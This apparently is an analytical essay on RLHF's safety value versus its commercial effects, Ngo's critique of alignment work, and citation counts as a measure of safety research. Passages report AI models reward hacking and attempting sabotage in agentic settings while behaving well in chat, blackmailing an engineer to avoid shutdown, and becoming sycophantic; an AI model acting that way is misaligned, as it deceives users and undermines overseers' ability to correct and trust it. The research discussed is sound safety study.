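But nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Habryka relied on guesses by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that Microsoft had used ordinary imitation of chat transcripts. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done this badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, but two earlier models trained without RLHF, text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, did not. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation, but he was sceptical and offered a bet.

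Another comment suggests why both sides could be partly right. RLHF may improve good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent terrible ones. Tests of average quality would then make it look unimportant, while a company worried about its reputation might not release a chatbot without it. If so, RLHF was commercially valuable because it prevented bad behaviour, and we can't count that as a safety benefit without also counting the investment it attracted.

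### Ngo's history of the field

Richard Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021. In his August 2026 essay *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI capabilities that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

He finds the same pattern at three companies. At OpenAI, several researchers with safety motives worked on WebGPT, a system that could search the web, partly because they thought looking things up would make models more honest. ChatGPT used much of WebGPT's code, and a member of the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said that the raw models weren't compelling to talk to and that a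 real chatbot needed RLHF. At Anthropic, researchers built a general-purpose assistant to have something they could make helpful, honest and harmless.

This weakens the argument that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. Perhaps somebody would have, but in 2022 the most likely candidates were other people who said they cared about alignment, and many of them were making the same argument. If they had all held back, the delay could have been longer than any of them expected.

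If other people would soon have invented RLHF anyway, Christiano deserves less blame for speeding up AI, but also less credit for whatever safety RLHF brought. One commenter on Ngo's essay called it accounting fraud to credit RLHF with its good effects while assuming its bad effects would have happened anyway. Christiano is fairly consistent on this point. He said that developing RLHF early was valuable because it let people start on the next method sooner. Ngo replies that the next method essentially never came, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems.

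Ngo is also suspicious of the overhang argument, which safety researchers had used to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public understanding. He argues that if people speed up everything that might hold AI back, nothing will be left to slow it down later. A commenter replied that Ngo had misread the argument. According to the commenter, the claim is that progress will be slower during the dangerous period, because less computing power will be available then, and not that powerful AI will arrive later. The reply is reasonable, but it holds only if the extra attention doesn't also increase the supply of computing power, and the commenter conceded that it might.

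Ngo's main complaint is that the field accepted convenient arguments too easily. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He thinks nobody can estimate such effects reliably, and that people with jobs and reputations at stake shouldn't trust their own estimates.

### A misread figure

Christiano had said that imitation would have done nearly as well as RLHF. One of Ngo's counterarguments cites OpenAI's statement that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Ngo adds that this GPT-3 had been trained to imitate good answers, citing the first figure of the InstructGPT paper. If that were right, adding RLHF to imitation would have helped more than making the model 100 times larger.

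But the GPT-3 in that statement had no such training. Ouyang and colleagues write that the two models have the same architecture and differ only in that InstructGPT was fine-tuned on human data. The confusion probably comes from the figure's vertical axis, which shows how often people preferred each model's answers to those of the large imitation-trained model. The caption separately compares the small InstructGPT with plain GPT-3. The famous result therefore combines the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning, and we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

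Another comparison in the paper does address Christiano's claim. Paid labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the imitation-trained baseline 73.4% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. This substantial advantage is hard to reconcile with the view that RLHF barely affected answer quality. But it is much less dramatic than Ngo's version, and the labellers' preference doesn't show that the public would have ignored a slightly worse ChatGPT.

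In a footnote, Ngo passes on a warning from Beth Barnes, who founded METR, that the result was probably inflated because OpenAI trained the model on the preferences of the people who later judged it. He first wrote that this didn't change his point much, but later conceded in the comments that it could lower the number a lot. Ouyang and colleagues had checked for part of this problem. Other labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The team also trained reward models on some labellers and tested them on others, and accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. However, the new labellers came from the same contracting firms as the original ones, so the two groups may have shared tastes that ordinary users didn't have.

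Ngo also states as fact that Microsoft didn't train Sydney with RLHF. This was a guess in 2023, and his essay gives no new evidence for it.

These mistakes weaken his case that Christiano's defence was unreasonable, but not his point about the three companies. Ngo also said he had moved somewhat towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. This was after a commenter told him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of mainstream alignment research, had approved of the 2020 paper on summaries, mainly because it measured how performance breaks down when a model is trained too hard on its reward.

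### What the other side of the ledger might hold

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, wrote the most detailed reply to Ngo. He accepts that many of the alignment projects Ngo lists made AI more commercially valuable. But he thinks this is almost unavoidable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. A method that fixed deeper problems would probably improve the products too. A method's commercial success is therefore weak evidence about whether it was worth developing.

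Marks wants a proper account of the benefits. He thinks current models could do a lot of damage but mostly refrain. He is also glad that they reason in language people can read and are useful for tasks that no program can grade, such as investigating another model's behaviour. AI might have developed without any of this. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of this to luck.

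Marks also defends RLHF as a baseline for research, a benefit that doesn't depend on its use in commercial models. If researchers had started with debate, and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the debate helped or whether any training on human judgements would have done as well.

Another commenter argued that safety work has little value if companies want it for their products, because the companies will do it themselves as soon as they need it. Solving such a problem early takes time that safety researchers could have spent on problems no company cares about. Someone else objected that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to work on, but not obvious enough to make the world wait for a solution. Companies might then release a system with the fault only half fixed, and earlier work would have helped.

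### A negative alignment tax

The case for welcoming commercial use starts from competition. If a safety method makes a model worse, companies that use it may lose customers to those that don't. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that the best methods would make models safer and more capable, so that even a company with no interest in safety would have to adopt them. Its main example is RLHF. The post says RLHF made models less toxic and dangerous, and that the leading companies adopted it because they couldn't compete without it.

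The size of the tax seems to depend on the model. Even the largest InstructGPT model did somewhat worse on a few standard tests after training. The post quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic reported that similar training improved the capabilities of its large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

The post also describes a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Respondents expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work than they were. The survey shows that this kind of work is widely accepted in the field, but not that the field is right to accept it, and many respondents would have had a personal interest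 in the question.

An objection in the comments is that RLHF bundles two things together. People reward answers for being helpful and for being harmless, and most of the commercial gain could come from the first. Suppose a company scores three versions of its chatbot for usefulness:

| Training | Usefulness score (invented) |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 60 |
| Preferences for helpful and harmless answers | 77 |
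| Preferences for helpful answers only | 80 |

The safer chatbot has an alignment tax of 60 − 77, or −17 points, compared with no preference training. But a company that already knows about RLHF will compare the second version with the third, which makes the tax 80 − 77, or 3 points. Competition explains why the company uses RLHF, but not why it would keep the part that makes the chatbot harmless. Customers, regulators and bad publicity might explain that.

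Another commenter distinguished the cost of safety work today from the extra cost of making a future, very powerful AI safe. Today's cost can be negative even if the later one is large. The post's authors agreed. RLHF could improve every chatbot on the market without helping to make a much more powerful system safe.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, also rejects the division between alignment and capabilities work, but draws a darker conclusion. In a 2023 essay, he argued that most concrete alignment work is capabilities work. He thought AI would still be a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users quickly taught to post racist messages. He compared practical alignment work to the controls that decide when a nuclear bomb explodes, without which nobody would build the bombs. He called this a dilemma and didn't conclude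 that people should stop, because such work may also be the only way to make AI safe.

Nielsen's argument suggests that subtracting capabilities citations from safety papers' counts would not isolate their safety value. If a method improves both safety and capabilities through the same change in a model's behavior, such as not insulting users, a paper on that method can't contribute to safety without also contributing to capabilities.

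### What preference training does for safety

The safety benefit of adoption depends on whether preference training makes models safer in situations that matter. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) separates faults that better practice could fix from limits of the method itself. Two of those limits are that people can't reliably judge work that is too difficult for them, and that a model can behave badly in new situations even if every reward in training was correct.

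The first limit includes cases where people prefer worse responses. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become too sycophantic. The company said its changes, which included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. More human feedback made the product worse in this case, at least as OpenAI used it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix the problem, and did so within days.

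Faults that users don't see are more worrying. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks where cheating earned a high reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training hadn't rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. After RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

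This result is close to the worst case for the argument that commercial use is a safety benefit. A company could use RLHF, see that the model behaves well as a chatbot, and then sell it as an agent that behaves badly. The experiment was designed to make cheating easy to learn, so it doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, but it shows that good behaviour in conversation is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

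Later work has tried to make alignment training carry over better to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began with fictional dilemmas in which models from several companies had sometimes taken drastic action, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a Claude model on very similar dilemmas improved its score on this test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas worked better and reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the training cases looked quite different.

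Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the company's shorter account of this research, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of test cases. Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. This is real progress, but not all of it is due to RLHF. The researchers also had to choose what to teach and how to explain it, and much of what helped was text about good behaviour rather than people's choices between two answers.

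What a model learns from alignment training can also depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models were supposed to behave, then gave them further alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. Two companies could therefore use the same paper's method and get different safety benefits.

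Preference training has probably made ordinary conversations with chatbots safer, which is a considerable benefit because more than a billion people now use AI. The evidence that this training makes models safe as agents, or under pressure, is much weaker. Someone who cares mainly about everyday harm should therefore give commercial adoption more credit than someone who cares mainly about a future AI takeover.

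### Turning the positions into weights

These disagreements affect how papers rank. Suppose paper A has 100 safety citations and 1,900 capabilities citations, while paper B has 300 and 100. If a safety citation counts as 1 and a capabilities citation as w, their scores are:

A = 100 + 1,900w

B = 300 + 100w

A ranks higher if 1,800w is more than 200, which means that w must be more than 1/9, or about 0.11.

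| Weight of a capabilities citation | Paper A | Paper B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 400 | A |
| 0.5 | 1,050 | 350 | A |
| 1/9 | 311 | 311 | Tie |
| 0 | 100 | 300 | B |
| −0.1 | −90 | 290 | B |

An ordinary citation count gives each capabilities citation a weight of 1, which puts A far ahead. Christiano's defence doesn't require nearly so high a weight. The threshold means that A comes out ahead if more than one in nine capabilities citations reflects as much safety value as a typical safety citation and the rest reflect none.

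Someone who thinks companies would have fixed the same problems anyway should choose a weight near 0. The argument for a negative alignment tax supports a positive weight, but only for methods that make models safer in ways that matter. Habryka's view suggests a negative weight. A weight of only about −0.05 would cancel out A's safety citations, bringing its score to zero.

The weight is the benefit of adoption minus the harm, both measured in safety citations. Suppose each capabilities citation brings a benefit of 0.15 and a harm of 0.02. The weight is then 0.13, and A ranks higher. The midpoint of Habryka's estimate of the time lost to ChatGPT is 12 weeks, nearly five times Christiano's midpoint of 2.5 weeks. If the harm is also about five times as great, or 0.10, the weight falls to 0.05 and B ranks higher. Their disagreement about the time lost could therefore reverse the order of the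 papers, even if they agreed about the benefits.

Any fixed weight per citation would also be wrong, because the thousands of papers that later cited InstructGPT didn't each add the same amount of harm or benefit. If RLHF sped up AI, it did so mostly through a few decisions, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Many of the citing papers only recorded a choice that researchers would have made anyway.

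It may be better to estimate the effect of adoption once for each paper and add it to the paper's safety citations. Paper B has 200 more safety citations than Paper A, so A would rank higher only if its adoption did more good than B's by an amount worth more than 200 safety citations. People could then argue about the disputed judgement directly instead of basing it on the 1,900 capabilities citations.

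## What citation counts reward when they are used to judge safety research

People in AI safety use ordinary citation counts to rank organisations, choose papers for reviews, argue about companies and recruit researchers, though many warn that the counts are only a rough guide.

### Who uses citation counts

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, ranks organisations by how many AI safety articles they publish and by how many of those articles are among the 10% most cited of their year. The second ranking has had a different leader in each edition. Google came first in *The state of global AI safety research* (covering 2017 to 2022), Carnegie Mellon University came first in *Still a drop in the bucket* (2018 to 2023), and Tsinghua University leads in *AI safety* (2019 to 2024).

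These periods overlap so much that new research is unlikely to explain all of the change, and ETO's data probably changed too. The number of articles with American authors fell from about 13,500 in the second edition to 11,829 in the third, even though American output was growing.

In the latest edition, each measure has its own winner:

| Organisation | Articles | Highly cited articles | Citations per article |
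|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 126 | 90.3 |
| Tsinghua | 588 | 145 | 56.5 |
| Google | 363 | 119 | 199.5 |

Google's 119 highly cited articles average 540 citations each, so they account for almost 90% of its total. The figures don't show how many of these citations come from safety research. ETO also defines AI safety very broadly, and its first survey included data poisoning, gender bias and explainable machine learning. A company could therefore rise in the ranking because many engineers use one of its tools.

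In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues used citations to choose papers for a study of what alignment researchers mean by human values. They started from four papers with more than 1,000 Google Scholar citations each, including InstructGPT and *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They then collected 576 papers that cite these four, sorted them by citation count as "a weak proxy" for quality and impact, and kept the 94 that were about value alignment.

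Most of the 94 papers don't define values and rely heavily on people's preferences instead. But three of the four starting papers are about training on human preferences, and papers that cite them are likely to be about preferences too. The result therefore comes partly from how Smart and colleagues chose their sample. A sample that started from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and a few works of moral philosophy might have given a different picture of the field.

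People also use citation counts to argue about which companies do the most for safety. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one person doubted that the safety community had done much to advance interpretability. Another replied by comparing companies' citation counts for interpretability papers with their scores from a site that rates AI companies on safety. The second person warned that the counts came from a quick Semantic Scholar search, and that Anthropic's were affected because it doesn't post its papers to the usual preprint server.

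MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, advertises more than 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59 (59 publications with at least 59 citations each). It reported 5,200 citations in an earlier recruitment post and 7,400 in the post for summer 2026. By the winter 2027 post, the number of publications had grown by about 40% since summer 2026, while citations had more than doubled. Most of the new citations probably went to papers that already existed, so the total would have risen a lot even if the fellows had stopped writing. Under "Our track record", MATS also lists the number of alumni working in AI safety and the initiatives they have founded, so it doesn't ask applicants to judge it by citations alone.

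### A study of 521 safety contributions

A study posted on LessWrong in 2026 used citations to help settle a dispute about whether safety research needs the most advanced AI models. Anthropic has given this need as a major reason for its existence. Critics think researchers can do most of the important work with theory or weaker models, and that building stronger ones mainly adds danger.

The study's author collected 521 papers and posts from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how far each one's main result depended on frontier models, the most capable models of the time:

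1. The result didn't depend on experiments with AI models. An example is a 2022 paper that defines reward hacking mathematically.
2. Smaller, older or specialised models were enough.
3. More capable models strengthened the work, but weaker ones could also establish the main result. One example is a study of models that blackmail people in fictional scenarios. Some of the models that did this were below the frontier.
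4. The result required a frontier model. OpenAI's work on teaching its o1 model to reason about safety rules is in this group.

The model scored 477 contributions and marked the other 44 as having too little evidence to score. A separate analysis covered the most cited quarter, those with at least 45.8 citations a year as of August 18, 2026.

| Score | All scored contributions (477) | Most cited (96) |
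|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| Median score | 2 | 3 |

Very little safety research needed a frontier model, even among the most cited work, but the most cited work did depend more on capable models. The 7.3% is only seven papers. If citations were unrelated to the score, we would expect two or three, and seven or more would occur less than 1% of the time.

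Companies that build frontier models contributed to 36.3% of the work with known affiliations and 52.0% of the highly cited work. About 30% of their papers were highly cited, compared with 16% of other papers. Their papers also had higher average scores (2.53 against 2.19). The study doesn't separate the effect of company involvement from the effect of the score. Papers from famous companies may get more citations because the companies attract publicity, and may use advanced models because the companies have them.

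The scores are uncertain. The author checked only ten by hand and agreed with the language model on five, so the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. All five disagreements were by one level, and the model gave the higher score in four. None involved a score of 4, so the check doesn't test how reliable that category is. Another test gives that category some support. The author had the model score 100 papers under three versions of the instructions, and even the version most favourable to frontier dependence put only 5% in the top category.

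The change in the median is much more fragile. Of the 96 highly cited papers, 43 scored 1 or 2. If six of the others should have scored 2 instead of 3, the median would fall back to 2, and the reported disagreements were about exactly this boundary between 2 and 3. Highly cited papers would still have a higher average score, unless the mistakes were concentrated among them.

### Needing capable models and improving them

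The study measures what researchers needed to do their work. It doesn't measure what other people did with that work afterwards, so these results don't show that highly cited safety work advances capabilities.

A paper's score on this scale can be a very poor guide to how much it helps capabilities. The 2017 experiments on human preferences used simulated robots and Atari games, so they would presumably score 2, but their method became a standard part of commercial chatbots. Interpretability also scores low, with 86.5% of its 104 papers at 1 or 2, but designers of new architectures used the explanation of induction heads, which researchers can study in tiny models. The blackmail study scores higher than either, and it's hard to see how it would help anyone build a more capable system.

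Treating citations as a sign of importance creates a different problem for the study. Suppose two papers are equally valuable for safety, and each gets 30 safety citations a year. One tests the latest chatbots, so it gets another 20 a year from people who build chatbots. Its total of 50 is above the study's cutoff of 45.8 for highly cited papers, while the other paper's 30 is well below it. If this happens often, the important papers will seem to depend on capable models, even though the extra citations had nothing to do with safety.

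The study describes citations as a weak proxy for importance because of age and coverage, but its reasons don't include inflation from capabilities use. This inflation matters because the results for highly cited work are the best evidence in the study for the companies' position. If the companies' products help determine which safety papers get cited, those citations aren't independent evidence that safety research needs the companies' models.

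We don't know how much of the difference this explains. Capable models may also make safety research better, for example by showing behaviour that weaker models can't produce. To find out, someone could choose the important papers by another measure, such as safety citations or votes from experts who hadn't seen the counts, and check whether those papers still score higher.

### From citations to careers and topics

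If use in products brings a paper more citations, and citations help researchers get jobs and grants, then researchers have a reason to choose topics that are useful for products. The evidence is strongest for the first of these three steps and weakest for the last.

Product use probably raises citations, at least for methods like RLHF. Within safety research, MATS's *Winter 2024* allows a small comparison, because it lists citations for papers by fellows who took part at the same time. A paper showing that language models favour their own answers when they act as judges had 449 citations in August 2026. The finding is useful to safety researchers who want one model to supervise another, but also to any company that uses a model to grade its chatbot. A mathematical paper on whether an agent that accepts being shut down will still do so in a slightly different setting had 2 citations.

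But other papers from the cohort don't fit this pattern as well. A mathematical analysis of a weakness of RLHF had only 9 citations, so studying a commercially important method isn't enough to get a paper many citations. An experimental paper that tests published explanations of what happens inside models had 2, as few as some of the theory papers. Theory may also get fewer citations because it is hard to read, or because it hasn't yet led to anything.

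Citation counts also depend on a work's format. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post (45%), which citation indexes mostly omit. The LessWrong study found citation counts for only 409 of the 521 contributions, so a ranking by citations would leave out more than a fifth of the work that reviewers had thought worth listing.

There is less evidence that citations lead to jobs and money. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* recommends continuing to score applicants on their publication record because it helps predict whether they will publish later, but also calls publication a "narrow" outcome that misses other kinds of impact. So a good publication record can help someone get into the field, but the analysis doesn't show that highly cited papers help more than others. In a survey of MATS alumni, 30 people said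 the programme had helped by strengthening their résumé, and 32 said it had improved their skills. Successful alumni were more likely to respond, and the survey didn't ask whether citations had got them a job.

Nobody seems to have tested whether safety researchers choose topics in order to be cited. They do respond to other publication pressures. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said the company's review process influenced which projects people took on, since nobody wanted to spend months on a paper they might not be allowed to publish. Citations probably influence some researchers' choices in a similar way, but this is conjecture.

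Companies' incentives could produce the same pattern even without citations. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* considered how different kinds of safety research would affect a company's reputation, regulatory burden and products. It identified three areas where companies had published few or no papers and their incentives seemed unlikely to strengthen: safety among multiple AI systems, systems that are safe by design, and model organisms, which are models given a deliberate flaw so that researchers can study it. Its prediction about model organisms now looks too pessimistic, because companies sometimes fund research with no obvious use in a product, and Anthropic's 2025 experiment on reward hacking was roughly this kind of work.

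Funders' preferences also affect citation counts. Dan Hendrycks has attributed the popularity of one branch of interpretability partly to Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers, according to Transformer. If he is right, many people chose the topic because money was available, and the citations came later. A programme can also steer researchers away from a topic, as when MATS planned to reduce the dominance of interpretability in its research.

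Many researchers publish on forums, which is some evidence against a strong citation incentive. They could often turn a post into a paper and collect citations, but they don't. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked people outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy and didn't want to. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years also have less reason to worry about what a hiring committee will think in ten years.

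The incentive is probably stronger for people who want academic jobs. If so, citation counts might steer university researchers away from theory but have little effect on safety organisations.

One forum post advises alignment researchers to ask who will cite their work, because enthusiastic citations from people building faster language models may be a warning sign. This is sensible advice before starting a project, but it would be a poor rule for judging one afterwards, since a method can be useful to both alignment researchers and the people building those models.

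### Scrutiny from outside the field

The best argument for keeping citations is that they give people outside a small community some say in what counts as good research. An article in Transformer describes a field in which researchers, funders and company employees often work in the same buildings, live together and date each other. Much of their work appears on forums or company websites without formal peer review. Critics quoted in the article worry about groupthink, and some natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with the academic literature.

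A researcher who wants citations from the capabilities literature has to write for strangers, explain the method and publish where they will find it. Some of those strangers will try the method and find that it doesn't work, and they have no friendships in the safety field to protect. Counting only safety citations would remove the effect of product use, but we would lose some of this outside judgement.

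But a paper can be cited without anyone checking its claims. Liu and colleagues found that many citations only mention a work. An engineer who cites InstructGPT to explain how a chatbot was trained has no reason to examine its claims about safety. Capabilities researchers who use a method do test whether it works for their purposes, which gives valuable evidence about its usefulness rather than its safety. The outside readers who would help most are those who try to reproduce a safety result or argue against it, but their citations count the same as any others.

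Peer review provides scrutiny more directly than citations do, and a paper can get it without becoming popular. But it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in this field.

### Other signals and how to game them

The main alternatives cost more than looking up a number, and people could manipulate each of them. The hours below are rough estimates for a single paper:

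| Signal | Cost | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation count | Almost nothing | Choose a popular topic |
| Panel of three experts | 6 hours | Appoint friends |
| Safety citations, from a sample of 400 | 134 hours | Trade citations with other safety researchers |
| Documented use in safety practice | A few hours, plus checking | Arrange a token use |

The estimate for the panel allows each expert two hours per paper. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, one of the sources for the LessWrong study, spent about two hours on each entry and stresses that its writers aren't specialists in most of the subjects. Experts might be faster, but they would need to examine each paper more closely. At this rate, a panel would need about 564 hours to judge all 94 papers that Smart and colleagues kept. Coding a sample of 400 citations would take almost a quarter of that time and assess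 only one famous paper.

Experts can also judge a new paper that nobody has cited yet, and they can judge a forum post as easily as a conference paper. But they often disagree, as the two NeurIPS committees did when they rated the same papers. In a small field, many qualified experts will know the authors or compete with them for grants.

MATS has used a panel of advisers to help choose its mentors. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd defends keeping their names secret, as journals do with reviewers, so that they can give honest opinions without fear of reprisals. He accepts that the integrity of the process then depends on the people running it. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether an adviser is a candidate's friend. A funder could reduce this problem by including a few people from outside the field and publishing the reasons for each decision, but not who gave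 them.

Counting only safety citations would remove most of the advantage that InstructGPT gets from chatbot developers. It would also make the counts much smaller and therefore easier to manipulate. If a theory paper had ten safety citations, five friends who each cited it once would raise its count by half, whereas five more citations would make no visible difference to InstructGPT's total. Researchers could also add a sentence about safety to the introduction of a product paper, and anyone classifying citations by the citing paper's stated aims would have to accept it. Even honest safety citations favour big subfields over small ones, so interpretability would still have an advantage over theory.

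A more direct way to judge safety research is to ask how people have used it to make AI safer. For example, *Best practices already exist* reports that its authors used the paper on blackmail in most of their presentations to policymakers. Anthropic also uses blackmail scenarios to test its models. The LessWrong study lists 156 citations for the blackmail paper, far fewer than InstructGPT has in any index, so the count alone gives little idea of how much people have used it.

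This kind of evidence needs checking. A presentation to policymakers shows that a result is persuasive or easy to explain, not that it is correct. A company could run a safety test, mention it in a report and ignore the result. A funder should therefore ask what changed because of the research. For example, a company may have delayed a release or added a safeguard, or a regulator may have dropped a rule. Authors can usually list such changes in a few hours, but someone else has to confirm them with the people involved, who may not want to discuss a company's internal decisions.

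Documented use would also favour researchers at large AI companies, because they can put their own methods into practice. Theory would do badly again, since it may take years before anyone can build a safeguard on a theorem. To judge theory, a funder has little choice but to ask people who understand the mathematics whether it's any good.
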